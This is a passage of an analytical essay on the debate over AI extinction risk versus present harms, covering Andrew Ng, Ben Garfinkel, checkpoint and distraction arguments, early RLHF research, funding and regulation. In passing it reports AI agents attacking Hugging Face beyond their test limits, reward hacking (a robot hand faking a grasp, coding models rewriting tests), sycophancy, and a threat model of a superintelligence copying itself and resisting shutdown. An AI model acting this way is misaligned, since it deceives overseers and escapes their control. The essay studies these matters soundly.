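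Ng based his view of how far off human-level AI was on machine translation. Translation programs had read nearly every text that existed in both English and Chinese, far more than a person could read in a lifetime, and they still translated much worse than people. He concluded that people must learn in a very different way, and that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. He was more worried about jobs. The following year, as Higginbotham (2016) reported in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, he told a conference that he didn't object to committees on killer robots but didn't want to serve on one.

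### From Mars to aviation

By 2023 Ng was making a different argument. When the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction that May, he wrote that he struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of it, according to Capital's *Andrew Ng, co-fondator Google Brain*. He accepted that AI brought other risks, such as bias, lost jobs and concentrated power. In October he told an Australian newspaper that some large companies were spreading fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source AI, and that licensing rules would crush innovation. SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023) also quotes Geoffrey Hinton's reply that he had left Google to speak freely about the threat.

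Ng has since become more dismissive of warnings about extinction. In September 2026 he called the latest ones science fiction and a PR wave meant to shape regulation, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*. In October he told a summit in New Delhi that talk of wiping out humanity is ridiculous because "technology just doesn't work that way", according to NDTV Profit's *'A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make'* (2026). In 2015 he had accepted that AI might turn evil one day, so in Russell's terms he has moved from deflection to denial.

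At the same summit, however, Ng said that keeping AI systems under control required important engineering work. Asked about the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and code, he described the faults behind it as engineering problems. He compared AI to aviation, where nobody can control aircraft perfectly but engineers have made them safe by repeatedly finding and fixing faults. So he now thinks productive safety work is possible, which he denied in 2015.

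His timetable seems to have shortened too. QOSHE's *Andrew Ng Says AGI Is Decades Away* (2026) reports that he expects AGI in decades. His "hundreds of years" referred to AI turning evil, which isn't quite the same event, but it would be odd to be sure that several centuries will separate the two. The evidence from translation was also soon out of date. In 2016 Google moved its Chinese-to-English service to a neural network and reported about 60% fewer errors on its own tests. Ng was right that machines need far more text than people do, but this was less of an obstacle than he thought.

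The Mars argument therefore no longer holds in its original form. Ng's case now depends on trial and error continuing to work, as it has in aviation. Aircraft engineers can learn from a crash because it leaves most aircraft intact. Ng and the people he accuses of hype disagree mainly about whether AI developers will always be able to learn from failures in the same way.

### Distance and lead times

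Other sceptics still say the danger is remote. The computer scientist Newport (2026) argues in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that nobody knows how to build superintelligent AI or whether it is possible, and that larger language models won't supply several key inventions that are still missing. AI companies answer that their models will make those inventions themselves. Newport regards this as a rehash of an idea I. J. Good put forward in the 1960s, and as a way to avoid discussing the technical obstacles.

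People closer to the laboratories can be just as sure of the opposite. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, as writing that "superintelligence is arriving", and Hinton as saying that Congress has "maybe a year" left to act. It is very hard to predict when something will be invented. Russell likes to tell how the physicist Ernest Rutherford, in a speech in September 1933, dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as moonshine. Leo Szilard, annoyed by a newspaper report of the speech, thought of the nuclear chain reaction almost at once. But engineers have expected practical fusion power within a few decades since the 1950s, and it has still not arrived.

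Because the timing of advanced AI is so uncertain, the possibility that it is far off is a poor reason for doing nothing. Garfinkel, who is sceptical of many arguments for AI safety, found the argument from distance one of the less compelling arguments against it. He thought it would be hard to put the chance of very significant developments within thirty years below 1%. In the forum thread *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* ("UFAI" stands for unfriendly AI), a commenter said MIRI held a similar position, that nobody should be confident of having all the time they need. Another commenter reported an intermediate view from Yann LeCun, that human-level AI isn't near and people should talk about its dangers but not yet act on them.

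Russell replied to Ng that preparation may take a long time, the same point he illustrated with the asteroid. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), he also challenged the Mars comparison, because nobody is trying to overcrowd Mars but companies are spending enormous sums on building AGI. He thought their work was more like a project to move the whole human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe when they got there.

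Suppose that preparing for AGI takes 15 years and that AGI is equally likely to arrive in each of the next hundred years. If people start now, there is a 15% chance that AGI arrives before they are ready. If they wait ten years, the chance rises to 25%. But this assumes that the first ten years of work are useful. If researchers spend them preparing for the wrong kind of machine, they will still need 15 years at the end of that decade, and the chance will be 25% either way. Lead times are therefore a good answer to the objection that the danger is distant, but not to the objection that early work is useless.

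### Waiting for a warning

A person can expect dangerous AI fairly soon and still prefer to wait, because there will be plenty of opportunities to stop it. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct this reasoning from books and the press and call it the "Checkpoints for Intervention Argument". It grants that superintelligence may be possible and may have goals that conflict with people's. But before such a system could destroy humanity, people would have to:

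- build it,
- give up control of the resources it needs, such as energy and chips,
- automate the whole economy, so that it no longer depended on human workers,
- let it have weapons of mass destruction,
- fail to switch it off.

People can intervene at each checkpoint, so they are able to prevent the catastrophe. Steven Pinker gives the shortest version, which is that the way to deal with a malevolent and tamperproof doomsday computer is not to build one. Blake Richards and three co-authors argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would try to preserve humanity, because it would need people as much as people need the plants that make oxygen. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, who had run Google, asked whether people wouldn't notice what was happening and turn the computers off. (By 2023 he was warning that AI could kill a great many people, though mainly through malicious use.)

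Swoboda and colleagues think that checkpoints after superintelligence arrives would be of very little use. Such a system would by definition be far better than people at planning and persuasion. It could make money on financial markets, break into military networks, and store copies of itself in many places. Power grids and banks could also come to depend on it so heavily that switching it off would do serious damage.

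This argument is convincing about the off switch but less so about the economy. A program that has robbed a bank still needs people to mine copper and run chip factories, at least until robots can do it. The philosophers assert that it would find a way round this, but they don't show how. Richards and colleagues draw too much comfort from this dependence, though, because needing human labour gives a system a reason to keep people alive but not to leave them in charge.

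The checkpoint before anyone builds superintelligence is more promising, but it works only if people can tell that they are about to build something dangerous and can agree not to. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that people can do either. AI models have gained abilities that their developers did not predict, and methods for examining how a model works internally can give plausible but wrong explanations. As for agreement, no leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for in 2023. That last piece of evidence is slightly dated, because by September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were calling for a slower pace, according to Asianet Newsable's *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings ‘More Science Fiction Than Science’*.

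*'Don't ship the product'* (Dina, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, says laboratories that can't control their models shouldn't ship them, and that he supports outside auditors. A check at release is sensible, but a system can do harm before anyone ships it. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test.

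A single cause, such as a race between rival countries, could also carry people past every checkpoint, so having many of them is less reassuring than it sounds. The argument shows that humanity could stop, which few people deny, but not that it would.

Gradual progress would make warnings more likely. In the interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Garfinkel said that if AI spreads through the economy step by step, people will probably see mild versions of any deep safety problem before they see extreme ones. He added that people can see a problem and still not solve it, as with climate change. Somebody also has to decide what counts as a warning, run the tests that would reveal it and have the authority to act on it. Those arrangements take years to set up, so even a policy of waiting for warnings requires some work now.

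### Working without the details

Ng's doubt about productive work is harder to answer if safety research depends on details of machines that don't exist. Garfinkel asked Lempel to imagine an ancient Greek who had noticed that some eels give electric shocks and that some materials are magnetic. This person could not have influenced nineteenth-century electrification. Garfinkel suspected that people in the early days of computing were almost as badly placed to influence present-day AI policy. The thorough discussion of safeguards that Good wanted by 1980 would have taken place before anyone had trained a neural network on billions of pages of text.

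This difficulty is more serious the further away the danger is. Garfinkel said that if AI transforms the world within twenty years, the systems responsible will probably be fairly similar to current machine learning, so researchers can experiment on similar systems now. If the change takes much longer, both the technology and the institutions around it may be so different that people today lack even the right concepts. People who expect AGI in 2200 can therefore reasonably doubt that present research will help, but those who expect it in 2035 need another reason to wait.

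Starting early has some advantages. Few people work on a distant problem, so each has more influence, and they can frame the issue before it becomes partisan. Lempel and Garfinkel discussed the geneticists who met in the 1970s to agree on rules for genetic engineering, decades before most of its effects. Some of their norms lasted, but others are now out of date, and Lempel said the rules don't cover some experiments that many people consider dangerous. The geneticists had a large advantage over Good, because by then they had already begun to splice genes in the laboratory.

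### Importance without leverage

In his 2018 talk, Garfinkel made a subtler objection than Ng's. He accepted that the distant future matters greatly, that technology will make it very different from the present, and that AI is likely to be among the most transformative technologies. But he argued that these claims don't establish that people should work on AI, because a technology can be important even if people can do little to influence its effects.

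Garfinkel asked his audience to imagine an Englishman in 1780 who wanted the industrial revolution to go well, in ways that would still matter today. It isn't clear that this man could have done much. When Lempel pressed him for ideas two years later, Garfinkel suggested helping a particular country to take the lead, or spreading inventions faster. But he pointed out that England's dominance had faded within about 200 years, and doubted that one person or even a large organisation could have changed which country industrialised first.

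In a later interview, Hear This Idea's *Ben Garfinkel on AI Governance*, Garfinkel argued that competition made the spread of farming and industry hard to prevent. Farming societies could feed more people than hunter-gatherers and took their land. Countries that hesitated to industrialise became easier to colonise. Even someone who foresaw the despotic empires that farming would make possible could have prevented them only by persuading everybody to give up farming for ever, because even a ban that had lasted 5,000 years would have failed as soon as somebody planted a few seeds.

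In 2018 Garfinkel considered three routes by which AI might still offer leverage, which he called instability, lock-in and accidents.

**Instability.** Competition over AI might lead to a war between great powers, for example by shifting the balance of power or making it easier to find and destroy an enemy's nuclear submarines. Garfinkel thought such worries were plausible but badly under-researched, so nobody knew how worried to be. He also doubted that a medium-sized war would affect the distant future, though he admitted this was a callous way to look at war.

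The Cold War suggests that such outcomes are not always settled in advance. Garfinkel guessed that if it were rerun many times with slight changes, one side would use nuclear weapons on the other at least a tenth of the time. But avoiding a war may only postpone it. If the risk of war were a constant 5% a decade, the chance of one would be about 40% over a century and over 99% over a thousand years. Preventing one war makes a lasting difference only if the risk later falls towards zero.

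Some decisions about how people design or govern AI might be locked in permanently. The American constitution still shapes politics after more than two centuries, and choices about religion have lasted for thousands of years. Garfinkel replied that such cases are rare, and that cases where people could have known in advance which choice was better are rarer still. He didn't expect any irreversible decision about AI soon. If people took a thousand years to hand control to machines, he saw little that anyone could do about it in 2018. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the important decisions much earlier, because they think a century of progress may fit into a decade.

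The風險 of an accident is that a very capable system might do something its designers never intended, with permanent results. In 2018 Garfinkel found the published case for this risk rather thin. It consisted mostly of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) and essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, and much of it predated the rise of deep learning. In the standard story, one system suddenly becomes far more capable than everything else, receives a simple goal such as making paperclips, and takes over the world to pursue it. In machine learning, by contrast, engineers usually choose the feedback first, and the system's abilities grow as it trains. Machines had also learned to recognise faces and fly helicopters, tasks nobody can define precisely, so it wasn't obvious why they couldn't learn human preferences too.

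He later decided that accidents were the route where AI differed most from farming and steam. Almost everyone wants AI systems to do what their users intend, so if researchers find a good way to ensure this in time, companies will adopt it without giving up a competitive advantage. If researchers find it too late, people might lose control of systems they can't switch off. The timing of this discovery could therefore determine which of two lasting outcomes occurs, unlike the timing of anything the Englishman of 1780 might have discovered.

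Like Shlegeris's hopes for adoption, this reply works best if safety requires little sacrifice. Garfinkel gave the example of Microsoft, which hurried to release a chatbot with its search engine Bing and frightened Google into hurrying too, though both products often made things up. He couldn't picture a company releasing a system that it thought had a 50% chance of killing everyone, but found it much easier to picture one ignoring a speculative risk of 0.25%.

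One reader of the 2018 talk gave another reason to expect leverage. A wheel has to be round, but several quite different kinds of AI might work, and an early design could stay in use because switching would be hard. If so, the people who choose that design have more influence than wheelmakers did.

Despite these doubts, Garfinkel favoured work on AI safety and governance. He knew of no cause that was certain to influence the distant future, so a few plausible ways for AI work to do so were enough to put it ahead of most alternatives. He also estimated that fewer than a hundred people were working on it with the long term in mind. The second reason is weaker now that 80,000 Hours counts a few thousand. He never thought the case was settled, partly because he suspected that AI was just more fun to talk about than other causes. In 2020 he was still uncomfortable with moving millions of dollars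 on the basis of a few blog posts.

### What became of the early research

Some safety research from before 2020 is now in everyday use. In 2017 Christiano, Leike and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They wanted to train a system to do things that people can recognise but can't easily define. They showed people pairs of short video clips of, for example, a simulated robot, and asked which clip was closer to what they wanted. A neural network called a reward model learned to give each clip a score, r, so that the scores predicted people's choices:

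P(person prefers A to B) = e^r(A) ÷ (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

The model predicts that a person will prefer clip A to clip B 73% of the time if A scores one point more, and 88% of the time if A scores two points more. The robot then practised whatever raised its score. With about 900 comparisons, it learned to do a backflip.

OpenAI applied the method to language models in 2019. In 2022 it reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released later that year, relied on the same method, so safety research that began with simulated robots and Atari games reached millions of users in a little over five years.

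The early experiments also revealed the method's main weakness. One simulated robot hand, which was supposed to grasp an object, learned to hover between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping it. Language models trained on people's approval similarly tend to flatter. The problem was still unsolved eight years after the experiments, in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it flattered users too much.

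This work may not have needed to start early. Companies wanted chatbots that followed instructions and would probably have found a similar method once they needed one. Critics add that the method made chatbots good enough to sell and so sped up the race to build more powerful ones. Christiano argued in 2023 that the benefits outweighed this harm, but the example is much stronger evidence that early research is useful than that it is safe.

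*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, has had more influence through the problems it listed than through the solutions it proposed. One of the problems was reward hacking, where a system finds a way to score well without doing the job. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might disable its vision. Coding models have since rewritten the tests meant to check their work. Researchers spent several years developing one of the proposed solutions, penalties for side effects, and testing it on agents that pushed boxes around tiny grids, but developers of language models have made little use of the results.

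More abstract research has had less success. MIRI worked on the mathematics of ideal reasoners, including how such a reasoner should assign probabilities to theorems it hasn't yet proved. The work produced some admired theory but no method that the makers of today's chatbots are known to use. In December 2020 MIRI announced that a separate research programme, begun in 2017, had largely failed. Shlegeris was at MIRI when he gave his research a 50% chance of being the right kind, and these results support his caution.

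Progress in AI also made one early problem easier. Many writers had worried about how to state human values precisely enough for a machine. A reader of Garfinkel's talk suggested that a capable enough system might be able to follow an imprecise instruction to do what people mean. Four years later, another reader noted that Anthropic was doing something close to this by having a model rewrite its own answers to be more ethical, then training it on the rewritten answers. People who waited for models that understood English would have avoided much of the earlier work on this problem.

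On this record, early work was most useful when researchers could test it on existing learning systems, even very simple ones. This weakens Ng's claim that nothing productive was possible in 2015, but partly supports his instinct that people should work on real systems. The sample is small, however, and theorists can fairly say that they designed their work for machines more capable than any yet built.

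### The Collingridge dilemma

Other technologies raise the same problem of when to act. David Collingridge, who studied technology policy at Aston University, described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't foresee its effects. By the time the effects are obvious, so much else depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was a British royal commission on the motor car, early in the twentieth century, which thought the most serious problem was the dust that cars threw up from untarred roads. By the time people knew much more about the harm cars could do, they had built suburbs that depended on them.

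People who want to wait for better information have to accept that AI will become harder to change in the meantime, as companies and governments come to rely on it. But rules written now may address problems that turn out not to matter. A law passed in 2015 to regulate AI would have had many rules about driverless cars and probably none about chatbots.

Collingridge didn't think better forecasting would solve the problem, so he advised people to choose technologies and policies that they could easily correct, to keep looking for mistakes, and to avoid depending on anything they couldn't replace. Garfinkel's policy advice in 2018 was similar. He was reluctant to recommend any substantial regulation, but thought governments should acquire more expertise and talk more to companies. Governments lose little by taking such measures if AI turns out to be harmless, and the measures make it easier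 to act quickly if it doesn't. But they don't help against a first mistake that nobody can undo, so people who think such a mistake is likely want much stricter limits without waiting for the evidence.

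## The view that the present harms of AI come first

People who put the present harms of AI first don't want to wait for a warning, because they think there have been plenty already. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches after facial recognition software wrongly matched his driving-licence photo to a picture of the thief. They held him for about 30 hours. In Scientific American, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender list wrongful arrests among the dangers of AI products already on sale, along with deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft through management software.

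Researchers can often measure these harms and check whether a remedy works. In 2018 the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' programs for guessing a person's gender from a photograph. The programs misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men and up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women. Within seven months all three companies had released versions that made far fewer mistakes about darker-skinned women. Hardly anyone who works on superintelligence can point to a result like that, so present harms easily meet the condition of leverage.

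General-purpose models have also brought new faults to old products. In a February 2026 interview with the AI Now Institute, Gebru said that older speech recognition misheard words but didn't invent whole passages. OpenAI's transcription model, Whisper, does invent passages, and doctors use it for patient notes. In one case it turned a remark about a man wearing a necklace into a claim that he had killed several people with a "terror knife". Gebru thinks such models can never be safe, because nobody has defined the task they are supposed to do.

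### People with little say

Gebru runs the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which she founded after leaving Google in December 2020. She says Google fired her, while Google said she had resigned. In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Gebru and three co-authors replied in a statement from DAIR (2023) that the letter was about imaginary "powerful digital minds" and ignored the exploitation of workers, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few companies. They wanted the people most affected to have a say, including migrants who face automated border controls, artists whose work companies had taken, and workers traumatised by filtering chatbot output.

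The journal *Nature* took a similar position in an editorial that June. *Big bang, low bar* (Price 2024) quotes the editorial's call to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editors compared warnings of extinction to a magician's sleight of hand and argued that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms attract investment and resist regulation.

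A company might benefit from warning that its product could one day end the world, because the warning advertises how powerful the product is and nobody can sue over an event that hasn't happened. If the company admits instead that its product gets innocent people arrested, it can expect them to sue.

### Truth, attention and power

These critics make three claims that people often treat as one. The first is that an AI catastrophe is too unlikely to deserve much thought. The second is that concern about catastrophe takes time and money away from present harms. The third is that companies and rich donors decide which risks count, and choose ones that suit them.

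Any of these claims can be true without the others. A company that sells smoke alarms may exaggerate the risk of fire even though the risk is real. Only the truth claim rejects the idea that future AI deserves concern. Someone who makes the attention claim can accept that future AI is dangerous and still deny that it should come first. The power claim is compatible with the whole premise, and people who expect AI to change the world have more reason to care who controls it.

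Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, made both the truth claim and the attention claim in a 2024 interview with *El País*, which Swoboda and colleagues quote. She called it "very unlikely and speculative" that AI would destroy humanity, and said that putting all the focus on this idea drew attention away from more important things. One of her reasons was that a superintelligent system would surely care about human values. This reason is weak because a system could understand people's values without sharing them, as a con artist can.

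Mitchell's more recent argument, in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026), is about reliability. She describes a school arithmetic problem about a boy who picks kiwis on three days. Several models did much worse on such problems when researchers added an irrelevant detail, for example that five of the kiwis were small. She concludes that success on a test is a poor guide to how a system will behave elsewhere. That is a good reason to doubt companies' forecasts, but it isn't very reassuring about safety, because an unreliable system can do a lot of damage if people give it enough to control.

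Newport thinks the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face points to more "cyber mayhem", not to catastrophe. But the attack makes it harder to sort AI risks into present and future ones. It harmed Hugging Face, and the agents were acting outside the limits of their test, which is what people who fear a loss of control had warned about.

### How unlikely is unlikely enough

Huw Price, a philosopher at Cambridge, answers the truth claim with a rule from risk management. The worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. In 1986 engineers at Thiokol, a supplier to NASA, warned that cold weather could make the seals on the space shuttle *Challenger* fail. NASA officials objected to a delay, Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers, and seven people died.

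Price suggests commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in ten million flights as a very crude upper limit on the risk to the species that people should accept from AI. A risk per flight isn't really comparable to a single risk to everyone, so the figure doesn't mean much. But even if the limit were one in a thousand, the 0.38% chance of extinction from AI that superforecasters gave in 2022 would be too high to ignore.

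AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns for accountability in automated decisions, published its position paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, by Müller and Spielkamp, in September 2025. Müller and Spielkamp criticize longtermism, which they define as the view that effects on the far future should dominate decisions today. They argue that longtermists multiply a small probability of extinction by an almost infinite number of future people and get a result that outweighs anything that happens to people now. The probabilities come from asking experts about an event without precedent, so the arithmetic makes guesses look precise. Müller and Spielkamp also hold that benefits elsewhere can't simply outweigh a violation of someone's basic rights.

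The criticism of far-future arithmetic is fair, but the case for concern doesn't need that arithmetic. A 1% chance of killing everyone now alive means 80 million expected deaths, without counting any descendants. At a one-in-a-million chance, the figure is only 8,000, and the argument does rely on future generations. People killed by an AI system in 2040 would have rights too, so the point about rights doesn't settle whether present harms come first.

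The critics' stronger argument is that nobody knows which probability is right. Price replies that decisions about new risks always depend on rough expert judgement, and that doing nothing is also a decision. His rule gives people a reason to take catastrophe seriously but no reason to neglect wrongful arrests, and he wants regulators to deal with both.

### The Distraction Argument

The attention claim is older than ChatGPT. Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022) already worried that stories about superintelligence might distract people from more pressing issues. Swoboda and colleagues state the claim most carefully, in what they call the Distraction Argument. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects, listed in the table below. Its second is that, if so, such talk distracts people from the real harms of AI today. Swoboda and colleagues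 ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

| Supposed effect | Does it exist, and does talk of existential risk cause it? | Would it distract from present harms? |
|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Funding for generative AI nearly octupled from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains this better | Not shown, since investment could support work on both kinds of risk |
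| Technology executives dominate the policy debate and ask to regulate themselves | They are prominent but not alone, and their existing wealth and power explain it better | Self-regulation could, but talk of existential risk strengthens the case for real rules |
| AI companies steer discussion towards future risks | There is little evidence that they do | Somewhat, if they also played down present harms |
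| Politicians concentrate on laws about future AI | Mostly not: California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk | In principle |

Swoboda and colleagues also reject the second premise as it stands. They argue that attention isn't always a fixed quantity and that worry about one danger can make people more alert to others. They conclude that the Distraction Argument is largely unsupported, but accept that the four effects could cause some distraction, if not a significant amount. As they word it, the argument's conclusion is only that talk of existential risk distracts people, by whatever amount, so they concede more than they seem to notice.

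Some of their evidence is also out of date. They cite President Biden's executive order on AI, which covered bias and fraud, as a sign that politicians hadn't forgotten present harms. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, the month the paper appeared. They also point out that interest in AI ethics held steady or grew while talk of extinction increased, but it might have grown faster without that talk.

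Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works for the Future of Life Institute, which wrote the 2023 pause letter and campaigns on these risks. His employer therefore has a stake in the paper's conclusion, which matters because the conclusion depends heavily on what counts as "significant" distraction. This doesn't make the reasoning wrong, and his co-authors come from universities.

### Headlines and worry

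Two political scientists at the University of Zurich ran a more direct test. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three online experiments from 2024 with a total of 10,800 participants. The first had 3,000 participants in the United States, the second had 1,500 each in the United States and Britain, and the third had 4,800 in the United States.

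Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each outcome was in the next ten years, and how large its impact would be.

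If headlines about existential risk distract people from immediate harms, people who read them should rate those harms lower than the control group did. The table shows the differences in ratings. The adjusted P-value is roughly the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, after allowing for the many comparisons in the study.

| Rating | Experiment | Effect of existential headlines | Adjusted P-value |
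|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | +0.28 on a 5-point scale | under 0.01 |
| | Third | +0.25 on a 5-point scale | 0.01 |
| | Third | +0.31 on a 10-point scale | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | +0.18 on a 5-point scale | under 0.01 |
| | Third | +0.12 on a 5-point scale | 0.22 |
| | Third | +0.14 on a 10-point scale | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | +0.36 on a 10-point scale | 0.37 |
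| | Third | +0.07 on a 10-point scale | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | −0.42 on a 10-point scale | 0.051 |
| | Third | +0.11 on a 10-point scale | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven results for immediate harm goes in the direction the attention claim predicts. It narrowly misses the usual 0.05 cut-off for statistical significance, and it disappeared in the third experiment, although that experiment wasn't an exact repeat because it had no British participants. People in the third experiment thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whatever they had read.

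*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, takes this to show that the attention claim "simply is not true". The experiments are too limited to show this, because they measured how people answered a survey after reading a few headlines, not the effect of years of news coverage. A participant can also rate every danger nine out of ten, but a foundation can't give the same million dollars to two projects, and a legislature has limited time. Critics such as Gebru mostly worry about what regulators, researchers and donors do, which the experiments didn't measure. Hoes concludes more modestly, in a University of Zurich press release, that discussion of long-term risks doesn't automatically come at the expense of present ones.

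### Money, staff and laws

The evidence on these scarcer resources is patchy. Müller and Spielkamp, citing a 2023 overview, report that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research, but they give no comparable figure for work on present harms. The sum also does not show that funding for AI safety reduced funding for work on present harms. Open Philanthropy's main alternatives included malaria and pandemics, so without AI safety the money might well have gone to those causes rather than to research on biased algorithms.

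In October 2025 other donors, a group of ten American foundations including MacArthur and Omidyar, promised $500 million over five years for work on how AI affects democracy, jobs, education and culture. The two totals cover different years and very different kinds of work, so they don't show which field is better funded, but work on present harms clearly still has some funding.

Technology companies have cut staff working on present harms and staff working on catastrophic risks. Microsoft closed its ethics and society team in March 2023, and OpenAI broke up its team for controlling superintelligent AI in May 2024. The loss of both teams suggests that concern about catastrophe wasn't simply taking jobs from ethics researchers. Both companies probably made the cuts because they were in a hurry to release products.

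A British example supports the attention claim better. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would focus on the most serious risks, not on bias. Officials openly chose one over the other, and the institute's researchers can't spend the same hour on both. But the institute's new work also included fraud and child sexual abuse, which are present harms.

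American laws from 2025 cover both present harms and the risk of catastrophe. In May, President Trump signed a federal law that made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes, and that required platforms, from May 2026, to remove such images within 48 hours of a complaint. In September, California required the largest AI developers to publish their plans for preventing catastrophes. Two weeks later, it required companies that offer companion chatbots to have procedures for users who talk about suicide. The same day, the governor vetoed a bill to stop employers from letting software alone decide whether to discipline or dismiss workers. Business groups had fought that bill, and concern about superintelligence had little to do with its failure.

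National politics supports the same conclusion. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's podcast episode *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) says that by March 2026 people had largely moved on from the fear of extinction that was so common in 2023. If that fear had been holding back protection against present harms, federal protection should have improved as it faded. Instead, as Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* recounts, Trump tried in December 2025 to use an executive order to stop states from regulating AI, after Congress had refused to pass a law that would do so. Such a ban would have applied to laws on both discrimination and catastrophe. This suggests that the main obstacle to action on present harms is opposition to regulation, not worry about the future.

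### Who gains from talk of catastrophe

The power claim needs different evidence because it could be true even if nobody were distracted. Müller and Spielkamp argue that existential risk is a convenient subject for AI companies. If AI stays controllable, the companies keep their profits, and if it doesn't, profits no longer matter. Meanwhile, safety research lets them look responsible without answering for present harms.

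They also give an example of political influence. In 2022 a fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the US Senate's work on AI. This shows that the funder had access, which other interest groups also pay for, but not that the adviser changed any decision. The senators' work ended in a list of recommendations that covered jobs and bias as well as catastrophe.

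Companies' behaviour only partly fits the claim. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the 2023 statement on extinction, but when California considered binding rules on catastrophic risk the next year, OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed them. Complying with a law costs companies money, while a general warning is free and may impress investors. According to *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe*, "doomer" has also become the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley, which would be surprising if talk of doom were good for business.

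The claim is stronger when it is about research in general. In *Timnit Gebru* (2026), a Scientific American interview, Gebru calls AI research "corporate-driven and sloppy" and wants funding that doesn't come from companies or the military. People who fear catastrophe have the same problem, since the companies building powerful AI do much of the research on controlling it.

### Two camps and what they share

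People often describe this dispute as between "AI ethics", concerned with bias and exploitation, and "AI safety", concerned with losing control. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, argue that these camps are partly caricatures. The labels "near-term" for discrimination and "long-term" for loss of control are also misleading, because discrimination will be around for a long time and a loss of control might do serious damage within ten years. Reserving "safety" for loss of control is misleading too, since a person arrested because of faulty software would surely call that a matter of safety.

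Bristow and colleagues think the main real disagreement between AI ethics and AI safety is about how likely AI is to escape human control. People in AI ethics mostly consider the chance negligible for the foreseeable future, and people in AI safety mostly don't. The two groups also tend to differ in their values. People in AI safety usually want to protect as many people as possible, including future generations, while people in AI ethics give priority to those who already carry the heaviest burdens. Evidence could narrow the disagreement about loss of control, but not the one about values.

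Mistrust makes both worse. Ethics researchers suspect that wealthy people worry about extinction because it is the only AI harm likely to reach them. Safety researchers complain that their opponents use insults instead of arguments. They compare fixing biased algorithms while ignoring the larger danger to rearranging the deck chairs on the *Titanic*. The quarrel was still going on in May 2026, when Bender and Hanna (2026), in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, mocked a panel that Senator Bernie Sanders had held on the existential threat of AI.

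The usual attempt to reconcile the two camps is to argue that both need the same remedies. Brauner and Chan, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, a 2023 article in *TIME*, argue that dealing with the current problems of AI could help prevent extinction. Audits, incident reports and liability are the obvious examples of shared remedies. An auditor with access to a company's model can test it for racial bias and for skill at hacking. A public record of small failures can warn people of larger ones. A company that has to pay for the damage its systems do will take more care with all of them. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay in *Noema*, adds that a flawed and not very intelligent system in control of nuclear weapons could kill millions, so work on ordinary faults is also work on preventing catastrophe.

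How much the two camps share depends on the details of each policy. California's law on catastrophes requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but a wrongful arrest like Robert Williams's doesn't count as one, so even an excellent reporting system could miss it. An auditor who is good at finding bias may not know how to tell whether a model is deceiving its testers. Liability works well when a firm can pay for the harm it causes, but badly for a catastrophe that would bankrupt the firm or leave nobody to sue.

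### Where the two concerns compete

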